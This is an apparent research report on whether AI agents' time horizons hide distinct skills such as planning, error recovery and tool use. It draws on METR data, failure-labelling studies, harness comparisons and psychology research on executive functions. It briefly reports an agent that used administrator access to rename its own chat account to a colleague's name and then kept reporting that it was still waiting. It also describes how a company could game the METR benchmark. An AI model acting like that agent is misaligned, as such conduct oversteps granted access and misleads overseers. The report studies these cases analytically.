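The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The data can't show which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains.

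In the two-agent example, an unsound plan could produce a low ratio even if the failure rate never falls. The ratio is 0.20 at *q* = 0.9 and matches Opus 4.5's at *q* = 0.84. But at that value the agent would fail 16% of even the shortest tasks. That is hard to believe for one-step questions, unless planning matters only on longer tasks.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon can also be low because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. On 90-minute tasks, it passes about 12% of the hard ones and 88% of the easy ones, so its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes. On three-hour tasks, it passes almost none of the hard ones and 77% of the easy ones, or 39% overall. A single constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would give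 25%. The agent's failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it stays constant on each task. Its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, which is 0.22 times its 50% horizon.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly. A suitable mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works can also produce it. The success curve alone therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and a low *k* isn't evidence of good error recovery.

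Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all of METR's runs had the same result. Their shared-slope baseline would predict about 60% if runs were independent and only human time mattered.

Suppose an agent attempts each task in a set six times and passes half the time on average. If every task is a coin toss, all six runs agree on only 3% of tasks. If the agent has a 95% chance of passing each task in one half of the set and a 5% chance on each task in the other half, the average is still 50%, but all six runs agree on about 74% of tasks. The high agreement in METR's data therefore suggests that the 50% success rate at an agent's horizon comes mostly from a mixture of tasks it nearly always passes and tasks it nearly always fails. GPT-5's results near its horizon, described earlier, had this pattern.

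This is evidence against the simplest half-life account, in which the risk of failure is the same in every minute of every task. Each task could still have its own constant failure rate.

The agreement figure could also help interpret planning failures. Suppose that *q* = 0.9 in the two-agent example and that a task has ten steps. If an unsound plan can occur by chance on any run, six runs all agree about 39% of the time. If the agent instead makes an unsound plan every time on one task in ten and a sound plan on the others, they all agree about 77% of the time. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but retrying can fix an unsound plan only in the first.

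### What the agreement leaves undecided

A task may produce six failures because it is hard for every model or because it is hard for this one, and the 83% figure combines the two cases. Only the second would suggest that models have different strengths, which we would expect if tasks required different skills and models differed in those skills. Nguyen and Fithian's item response version gives each task its own difficulty but still allows for extra agreement, because one ability value for the model and one difficulty value for the task don't fully describe how the model does on that task. Nguyen and Fithian don't identify what is missing, which could be a skill, a piece of knowledge or something peculiar to the harness.

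Errors in the human times would also raise agreement, because a strong agent will pass a ten-minute task every time, even if METR lists it as taking two hours.

The runs might also agree for reasons unrelated to the tasks, such as a server fault that affects every run launched at the same time. Zhao compared pairs of runs launched together with pairs launched at different times and found no clear difference in how often they agreed. But the test was weak. It detected a modest extra correlation among runs launched together at most 13% of the time in simulations.

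Zhao then used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task of the same kind once, because the total risk is the same. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for a mix of them. The task length at which an agent passes both of two runs half the time should then be 50% of its ordinary horizon. For the strongest models, Zhao's typical estimates imply about 76% on METR's original suite and 70% on the newer one. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

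The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. The confidence intervals from runs launched at different times excluded a constant rate for all five of the strongest models on the original suite and for three of the five on the newer suite. But when Zhao used only tasks with times from actual human attempts, the result was not clear for any of the ten strongest models. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. Its more secure finding is that none of its main analyses clearly showed a falling rate for any model.

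Even a clear result could mean either that an agent's errors accumulate as it works or that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one from the start. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. Zhao suggests cutting one task into nested pieces, running each piece repeatedly and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

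### Is length a stand-in for scarce training data?

Long tasks might be hard because models have had little practice at them. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a LessWrong post by someone who has worked at METR, says a likely cause is that developers train models on more short tasks than long ones. Short tasks are easier to make, and a developer can fit more of them into the same computing budget.

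Another post, *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, uses this to explain the growth in time horizons. It treats human time as a rough count of the challenging subtasks in a task, and an agent's failure rate as the share of subtasks it hasn't learned. Agents fail longer tasks more often because those tasks are more likely to include a subtask they haven't learned. Companies have increased training data roughly exponentially, so if the share of unlearned subtasks falls as a power of the amount of data, horizons grow exponentially too. On this view, agents improved because they had practised more of the subtasks, and gains on software tasks wouldn't carry over to fields with little relevant data.

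Some facts about METR's suite fit this view. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, and argues that models have almost certainly seen them in training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could train its model on the suite's known topics, cybersecurity and machine learning, and that passing just one or two more tasks could lengthen the model's horizon considerably. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the best models. Familiarity would also explain why runs agree so often, since an agent that has learned a solution would pass every time. One reply to *How to game the METR plot* accepts that single measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argues that the six-year trend, and similar trends on other datasets, are much harder to explain away.

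Replies to the data theory raise other difficulties. One commenter asks whether agents fail because certain subtasks are always beyond them or because every subtask carries some risk. The commenter reports that METR's results show a group of hard tasks, but agents occasionally pass some of these, so a fixed list of things they can't do can't fully explain the failures. Another argues that much progress in AI has come from models generalising better from the data they have. The post's author concedes that the theory doesn't readily explain why letting the same model reason for longer raises its success rate, since this adds no training data. The author guesses that extra reasoning helps on borderline subtasks, where the model has useful knowledge but might not apply it if it reasons only briefly.

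A shortage of data also wouldn't rule out an explanation in terms of skills. *5 hypotheses* separates the question of how training left models worse at long tasks from the question of what goes wrong when they attempt one. For the second, it offers five possible answers:

- Long tasks may demand more judgement about what counts as good work.
- They may need specialised knowledge, though the author doubts that this explains much on METR's suite.
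- They may give random errors more chances to occur.
- They may take the model into unfamiliar territory, where its own mistakes mislead it.
- They may require the agent to divide its time and computing power sensibly and to abandon an approach that is failing.

The last of these is largely planning and error recovery, and agents lack it perhaps because they trained on too few long tasks. The author also doubts that random errors fully explain the failures, because horizons differ greatly between fields. METR, for instance, found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and attributes the gap partly to poor perception. More training data might close that gap, but it would do so by improving a particular skill.

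## How can each skill be tested on its own, and what do the tests find?

Passes and fails don't show which skill an agent lacked. To find out, researchers can read failed runs and label what went wrong, or run controlled tests that change one thing, such as who makes the plan, and hold the rest fixed. Labelling works on ordinary runs of realistic tasks but depends on someone's judgement about causes. Controlled tests give better evidence about causes, though usually on simpler tasks.

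### Labelling failed runs

METR's sorting of 63 failed runs, described earlier, is an early example of labelling. The runs came from GPT-4 and o1, which are now long out of date, and one label covers both planning and tool choice. Kwa and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to go looking for information, and no label covers this weakness.

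Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, collected far more runs and lengthened the tasks deliberately. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, for example, and an agent that repeats a failed step fifty times doesn't turn it into a long task. In operating-system and database tasks, they inserted extra steps that an agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks. In website and simulated-robot tasks, they joined several short tasks into one. They gathered more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and a language model labelled the failures using seven categories:

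- missing a disturbance or change in the environment
- misunderstanding an instruction, or following an unclear one without asking
- making a false assumption
- choosing a bad plan or a bad order of actions
- building on earlier mistakes
- running into the limits of the agent's memory
- forgetting a constraint that it had been following

As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors made up a growing share of failures and came to dominate. This may be partly due to how the tasks were lengthened. Inserting steps gives an agent more decisions about order, and joining tasks gives it more goals to remember. Tasks lengthened only with routine work might not show the same shift.

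To check the labels, experts annotated 40 of the runs. The usual measure of agreement is κ (kappa), which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached 0.61 with one another, and the language model reached 0.84 with the humans. If chance agreement were 20%, the raters would have agreed about 69% and 87% of the time, so two people reading the same failed run would disagree nearly a third of the time. With only 40 runs, the 0.61 has a margin of error of roughly 0.18 either way. A model can learn to reproduce people's labels, including their mistakes, so the language model's higher κ doesn't show that it finds causes better than people do.

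HORIZON has no separate label for tool use or error recovery. In one of its examples, a shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent overlooks the error message and carries on as if the command had worked. Wang, Bai and colleagues classify this as an environment failure. By this report's definitions, the agent misread a tool's output, which is poor tool use, and didn't notice the failure, which is poor error recovery. So although planning failures dominate their results, this is weak evidence that tool use and error recovery matter less.

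### Where errors begin and why they survive

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems to find where each error began. Most of the tasks were research questions. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form covering the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence in the run that contradicted it, and how the agents reacted.

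The typical fault arose 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible another 67% of the run later. The table shows what the agents were doing when the fault arose.

| Activity when the fault arose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Setting the task's goal and limits | 13 |
| Planning or deciding what to do next | 24 |
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Reading a result | 10 |
| Checking progress or an answer | 9 |
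| Recovering from an earlier problem | 4 |
| Finishing | 1 |

Poor error recovery accounts for only 4 of the 95 runs if failures are labelled by where the error began, but it is the most common cause if they are labelled by why the error survived. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

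Planning and recovery also interact in these runs. The annotator judged that restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again, so an undo function in the harness would have done little to help.

These results call for some caution because a single instance of Claude labelled each run, with no second labeller for comparison, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. In a pilot, annotators disagreed about how to classify faults until the researchers gave them a decision tree. Systems of several agents can also fail in ways that a single agent can't, such as by passing information incorrectly from one agent to another.

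Some of the evidence doesn't depend on judgement. The researchers searched the text of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a system with a lead agent that directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the harness had then submitted an answer that no agent wrote. The people who originally labelled this data had mostly blamed one of the other agents, so they counted failures caused at least partly by the surrounding software as failures of an agent's skill.

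### Why one failure fits several labels

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

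The agent planned badly when it chose to rename an account, and it used the chat tool badly when it messaged the wrong person. It also failed to recover, because it didn't react to either of two observations during the run that showed what had happened. A labeller could justify attributing the failure to any of the three skills, since a better choice at any of several points might have saved the run. This ambiguity is to be expected if success requires all the skills at once.

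Labels also overlap because some describe a behaviour and others describe the mechanism behind it. An agent that forgets a constraint may produce a plan that violates it. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore let a run carry both labels, and argue that the pair is more useful than either alone. If the bad plan came from forgetting, the remedy is to keep a written list of constraints, and more training on planning might not help. Kwa and colleagues allowed one label per run, so their counts add up to the number of runs, but someone had to decide which cause to count. Because of this difference, the share of planning failures under one scheme isn't comparable with the share under the other.

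Even the step at which a run went wrong depends on whether one looks for the origin of the failure or for the decisive step, meaning the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Most of the runs in the November study came with a human label for the decisive step. In 37 of 88 runs, the fault that Claude identified as the origin came earlier than that step. Both answers can be right, because an agent might adopt a false belief at step 3 and still have an easy chance to discard it at step 12. Step 3 is then the origin, but one could reasonably call step 12 decisive.

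### Supplying the plan

A controlled test of planning compares an agent's performance when it has to make its own plan with its performance when the experimenter supplies one. Suppose an agent carries out a sound plan successfully with probability *x* and, as in the earlier calculation, has a probability *q* of making a sound plan and fails otherwise:

success with the plan supplied = *x*

success with the plan withheld = *q* × *x*

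*q* is the agent's pass rate without a supplied plan divided by its pass rate with one. An agent that passes 45% of tasks without a supplied plan and 60% with one has a *q* of 0.75, so it plans soundly about three times in four.

It is hard to give an agent a plan without giving it other help. In the data-conversion task described earlier, a good plan would include testing the program on the example files. That test exposed the wrong dates, so the plan would also provide much of the agent's error detection. A detailed plan may also name the right tools. The estimate of *q* then includes some recovery and some tool use.

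Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out steps when the plan and the necessary knowledge are supplied. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they couldn't reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer. In a related test that gave the models many words at once, those that could reason first did far better. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

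This shows that a model can have a short horizon even when it has no planning to do. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that models that fail on long puzzles cannot really reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct method for many steps before making a mistake, so they evidently knew the plan. But Sinha and colleagues always supplied the plan in their own experiments, so their results give *x* but not *q*, and can't show how much an agent would lose by having to plan for itself. Adding numbers is also much simpler than operating a shell or a browser, so success at it doesn't demonstrate skill with tools.

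### Introducing faults

Sinha and colleagues used the same number task to test whether the risk of error stays constant, as the error-and-repair formula assumes. They rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A drop in accuracy therefore meant that the model was making new mistakes, rather than carrying old ones forward.

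Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. Models that answered without thinking first thus became more error-prone after seeing their own errors, while models that reasoned before each answer did not. The experiment covers only part of error recovery, since it tests whether errors lead to more errors but gives the model no particular reason to go back and fix them.

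*Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, August 2026) tested repair directly. Fifteen models directed a simulated robot through household jobs such as packing food or tidying a desk. Each model received a description of the objects in view, chose one action at a time and had up to 100 steps. It attempted each of 84 scenes once without interference and once with each of six disturbances, for a total of 588 episodes per model. The table gives averages across the models for the tabletop scenes.

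| Disturbance | Change in success rate | Recovery rate | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action fails | −1.9 points | 26.4% | 35.8 |
| An object reverts to an earlier state, such as closed | +0.1 points | 33.7% | 22.6 |
| A correctly placed object moves away | −2.7 points | 28.9% | 30.3 |
| A correctly placed object moves to a wrong container | +0.9 points | 31.5% | 32.4 |
| A needed object ends up hidden | −10.4 points | 27.6% | 27.5 |
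| The task gains an extra object | −4.3 points | 41.0% | 19.4 |

Hiding an object did by far the most damage. It requires new planning as well as recovery, because the agent has to work out where the object might be and move whatever is in the way. The long recovery from failed actions is odd, because such a failure changes nothing in the scene and comes with an error message, so trying again should often be enough. Recovery may be long partly because this disturbance could occur several times in one episode, once for each type of action, while the others occurred at most once.

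For the failed actions, Wang and Li split recovery into two scores. At every step, the model had to state whether its previous action had failed and needed correcting and, if so, name the action and the objects involved. Detection is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of reported failures that were real with the share of real failures that were reported. The other score is the percentage of cases in which the model correctly named what had failed. Models were generally better at detecting that recovery was needed than at naming what had failed. Wang and Li describe the second skill as issuing an accurate recovery action, but naming a failed action is a diagnosis, and an agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still choose a bad repair.

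The detection score probably overstates how well the models would detect errors in ordinary work, because the harness reported each failed action and told the model when to declare that recovery was needed. In the data-conversion example, by contrast, the program ran without an error message, so the agent had to discover itself that the dates were wrong.

The recovery rates in the table have a different weakness. Every model's recovery rate was within about three points of its overall success rate. GPT-5.5, for instance, recovered from 78.6% of disturbances in tabletop scenes and completed 78.4% of the episodes. Good agents may be good at both, but a low recovery rate may also reflect failures unrelated to the disturbance, because an agent that stops early or runs out of steps leaves the disturbance unrepaired as well as the task unfinished. Comparing each disturbed scene with the same scene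 left undisturbed avoids this problem, and by that measure most of the disturbances made little difference.

### Observing and restricting tool use

A model can be much better at one part of tool use than at another. In the robot study, the robot could carry out 93.6% of GPT-5.4's actions in tabletop scenes. But 47.7% of the model's actions needlessly repeated earlier ones, and it completed only 23.1% of the episodes. Wang and Li interpret this as the model having trouble keeping track of what it had already done. The model would have scored well on a test that checked only whether each action was valid.

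*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) examines how agents choose tools in more realistic conditions. It has 60 tasks, such as sorting PDFs, arranging meetings by email and turning a football match into an illustrated report. Agents work in commercial or open-source harnesses with real shells, browsers and files. The scores allow partial credit, and the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 62.2%. The researchers counted every tool call for four of the models.

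| Model | Score | Tool calls per task | Web searches and page visits | Files read | Files written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 26.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 50.3% | 24.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | 31.4 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.8% | 28.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 have nearly the same score, but GPT 5.4 read four times as many files and used the web less than half as often. These counts describe how an agent works but don't measure how well it uses tools, because they don't show whether a call was necessary or whether the agent understood the result. MiniMax M2.7 made the most calls and scored far lower than the top two. Its extra calls might reflect poor tool use or a poor plan that required more searching.

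The researchers then changed the time limit, normally 5 to 20 minutes depending on the task. Halving it sharply lowered the score of every model they tested. Doubling it raised GPT 5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%. Ding and colleagues say that short limits leave agents too little time to carry out long plans or recover from failed tools, and that stronger models use extra time to troubleshoot. This is plausible, but time affects every skill, so a higher score under a longer limit can't show which skill benefited.

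Another test shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from medium to high, which might be expected to improve its planning. Its score fell from 52.6% to 45.0%, and it ran out of time on 15 tasks instead of 7. The model spent longer thinking and had less time to act. Without a time limit, the same change might have raised the score.

The test that comes closest to changing know-how directly gave agents reusable "skills", add-on packages for particular kinds of work. All four models tested improved at coding and creative tasks, and GPT 5.4 gained 22.4 points on coding. On social tasks, GPT 5.4 lost 48.5 points while MiMo V2 Pro gained 25.1, but there are only six of these tasks, so a few bad runs could account for swings of this size. The effect on overall scores ranged from almost nothing to 5.2 points.

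Changing the harness had a larger effect. MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9% in the Claude Code harness and 48.1% in Hermes Agent. The models' ranking also changed, with MiniMax M2.7 behind both GLM 5 and MiMo V2 Pro in OpenClaw, the benchmark's default harness, but ahead of both in Claude Code. Ding and colleagues note that runs in Claude Code were slower and more often hit the time limit. Someone who tested these models in only one harness could easily mistake a poor match between model and software for a lack of skill.

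### When the harness supplies part of the skill

The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and to condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

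| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use the same effort, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but makes almost no difference in the adapter, so experiments that varied only effort would reach opposite conclusions about whether it matters, depending on the harness.

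OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed when it lost this memory. The model thought at length about each action but made little progress. The official harness deleted its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model began to follow coherent strategies. Someone labelling the original runs could reasonably have blamed poor planning when the cause was lost memory.

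OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later tests with Astra found the same kind of effect. The two organisations disagree more about what makes a test fair. ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that treats every company's models alike, and it believes that a future general intelligence should cope with one. On this view, the adapter supplies a skill that the model lacks. OpenAI replies that its models were trained with their reasoning preserved and that customers use them that way, so the standard harness takes away a memory that the model normally has. The scores can't settle this disagreement, and comparing scores from different harnesses adds confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the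 standard harness.

Planning and tool use were harder to separate in a third harness, which let Astra write and run code. Astra built a set of programs for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Some of the planning took place in these programs, so planning well depended on using a tool well. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on long tasks, lists dividing credit between model and harness as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

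### What each method can establish

If two people independently read the same transcripts and agree that one agent planned badly and another misused a tool, their agreement is evidence that planning and tool use are distinct concepts. But labels from failed runs aren't enough to score the skills separately, because they leave out every run in which a skill worked. For example, an agent that makes twenty errors and repairs nineteen has one unrepaired error in its record, and so does an agent that makes one error and misses it. To score error recovery, a labeller would need to work out what share of all errors, including those in successful runs, the agent repaired.

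Labels also cannot establish what an intervention would do. An annotator judged that an earlier restore point would have saved 35 runs. Researchers could test this in a controlled experiment by restoring those agents to their state before the fault and running them again.

A controlled test can show that an intervention changes one skill without changing another, but only if it measures more than one skill. If a supplied plan raises an agent's success rate, planning was holding it back, but the result doesn't show whether its tool use or error recovery also changed. The results from the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses have the same limitation, because a single score rose and any of several skills might have raised it.

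The number task comes closer because it measures reliability on a supplied plan and resistance to past errors separately. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models carried out more steps but were no less vulnerable to their own earlier errors. Letting models think first improved both. This is the kind of result needed to claim that the two skills are separable, though the task is narrow and the models differ in more than size. Separate tests also let researchers compare scores across models. Schweim and Ahmad (2026) did this in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* and found that reasoning depth and error recovery were only partly correlated.

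A stronger design would test two interventions, supplying a plan and introducing a fault, both separately and together. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks on its own, 60% with a supplied plan, and 20% without a plan when the experimenter introduces a fault. If planning and recovery don't affect each other and their success rates multiply, the plan should also raise the pass rate by a factor of 1.5 when there is a fault, from 20% to 30%. A result well below 30% would suggest that the agent recovers mainly by making a new plan, and that a supplied plan helps little once events depart from it. A result well above 30% would suggest that the supplied plan included checks that expose the fault. In either case, the agent's planning and recovery scores would partly measure the same thing.

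## Do planning, error recovery and tool use come apart in people?

One number can summarise several skills fairly well if the skills rise and fall together. A defender of the single time horizon could argue that planning, error recovery and tool use are not reliably separable even in people, so there is little reason to expect them to be separable in agents. Psychologists test such claims in two main ways. They compare many people's scores on different tests to see whether skills are separable in scores, and they study people with brain injuries to see whether skills are separable by intervention, since an injury may damage one ability and spare another.

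### Correlations and the general factor

A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they fit a rising straight line exactly and 0 if they have no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% unexplained.

Scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and shape puzzles. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among tests. Factor analysis is the family of methods for finding a few unobserved scores, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among many observed ones. A test's loading is its correlation with a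 factor. If two tests have only the general factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.4.

A low correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure different abilities, because errors of measurement also lower it:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

*An Adaptable, Open-Access Test Battery to Study the Fractionation of Executive-Functions* reports correlations of only 0.25 to 0.48 among its tasks. Two of the tasks had estimated reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.41, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects what the test is supposed to measure. Scores on those two tasks would correlate at only about 0.39 even if both measured exactly the same ability.

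### Three executive functions

Psychologists come closest to studying planning and error recovery in their research on executive functions, the processes people use to control their other mental processes. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), Miyake, Friedman and colleagues gave 137 American college students nine simple tasks, three for each of three functions. Shifting means switching between tasks, such as adding three to one number and subtracting three from the next. Updating means replacing old information in memory with new, and inhibition means holding back a habitual response. Miyake and colleagues chose these three functions over planning partly because they could define them more precisely.

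Every such task also requires other abilities, such as reading or judging shapes. To reduce their influence, the researchers used factor analysis to extract what the three tasks for each function had in common. The table gives the correlations between the resulting factors.

| | Shifting | Updating | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Updating | 0.56 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Inhibition | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1 |

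A general factor with loadings of 0.61 on shifting, 0.92 on updating and 0.69 on inhibition reproduces these three correlations almost exactly. It would account for 37% of the variation in shifting, 84% in updating and 47% in inhibition. This is only weak evidence that a general factor exists, because one factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations.

The nine separate tasks provide a better test, since they have 36 correlations among them. A model with three correlated factors fitted these well. The fit became significantly worse when the researchers forced the three factors to be identical, and worse still when they forced them to be unrelated. They concluded that the functions overlap but are clearly distinguishable. The amount of overlap is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition runs from 0.30 to 0.96. Students also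 vary less in ability than adults in general, which tends to lower correlations.

The students also took some more complicated tests, two of which resemble planning and error recovery. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person moves discs one at a time between three pegs to reach a target arrangement, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Inhibition was the function that best predicted how many moves the students needed, although psychologists often call this a planning test. Miyake and colleagues explain that most people make whichever move brings the discs visibly closer to the target instead of planning the whole sequence, and go wrong when the correct move looks like a step backwards. In 68% of cases, a student's first error came where the best move was to block the target peg temporarily. A task that seems to need planning may therefore be a poor measure of it if people can complete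 the task without a plan.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is closer to error recovery. A person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and works it out from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the experimenter changes the rule without warning. Some people keep using the old rule, much like the agents in METR's transcripts that repeated failed actions. Shifting was the best predictor of these errors.

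The test closest to planning (the Tower of Hanoi) and the test closest to error recovery depended on different functions, which correlated at only 0.42. But each function explained only about 14% of the variation in its test, and the Tower of Hanoi apparently measured little planning. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between the two tests than of one between planning and error recovery.

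### How many factors are there?

Some of the same researchers later replaced the three factors with a common factor that affects every task, plus one factor specific to shifting and one specific to updating. Once the model includes the common factor, nothing specific to inhibition remains. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* describes the common factor as the ability to form goals, maintain them and use them to guide behaviour, often despite distraction. A weakness in that ability could plausibly harm both planning and error recovery.

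That paper calls the revised model well replicated, but other results are less consistent. A review with the same main title as the original study, *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, covered 46 samples with 9,756 people and found that researchers most often accepted different models for different ages. For preschool children, the model had only one or two factors. In *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity*, the three-factor model failed in data from 153 people, while a single factor fitted well. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023) also doubt the three-factor model in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*. They prefer a network, which describes the links between tasks without assuming that hidden factors cause them.

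The number of factors thus depends on who takes the tests, which tests they take and which models the researchers compare. Planning isn't a factor in the original model or its revision. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* criticises researchers for treating planning tasks as tests of a separate ability, when people complete them using more basic processes that other complex tasks also require. On that view, a person's planning score measures several things at once, as a time horizon does.

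### Evidence from brain injuries

A dissociation occurs when one skill gets worse or better while another stays the same. *Brenda Milner*, an article about the neuropsychologist's research, gives a clear example. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly at producing words but had normal verbal recall, while patients with damage to the left temporal lobe had the opposite problem. The first group's results alone might only mean that producing words was the harder test, and so the first to be affected by any injury. The second group's results make this explanation unlikely, which is why psychologists prefer double dissociations like this one to single ones.

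The best-known evidence that planning can be impaired while other abilities remain intact comes from Shallice and Burgess. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), they studied three people with injuries that included the front of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal lobe function. But according to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, standard tests rarely give people a chance to plan for more than a few minutes or manage competing tasks.

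Shallice and Burgess therefore devised two longer tests. In one, the patients ran errands on a London shopping street, where they had to buy items such as a brown loaf, gather the information they needed to send a postcard, and obey rules such as spending as little as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time among six tasks. Each part was fairly simple, and each test took only 15 to 30 minutes, but all three patients had severe difficulty and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients couldn't return to an earlier intention after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it.

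This counts as a planning failure here because planning includes revising the order of steps and deciding when to move on. The patients may have been able to make a sensible plan at the start. Tests in which people only describe a plan would not detect the problem.

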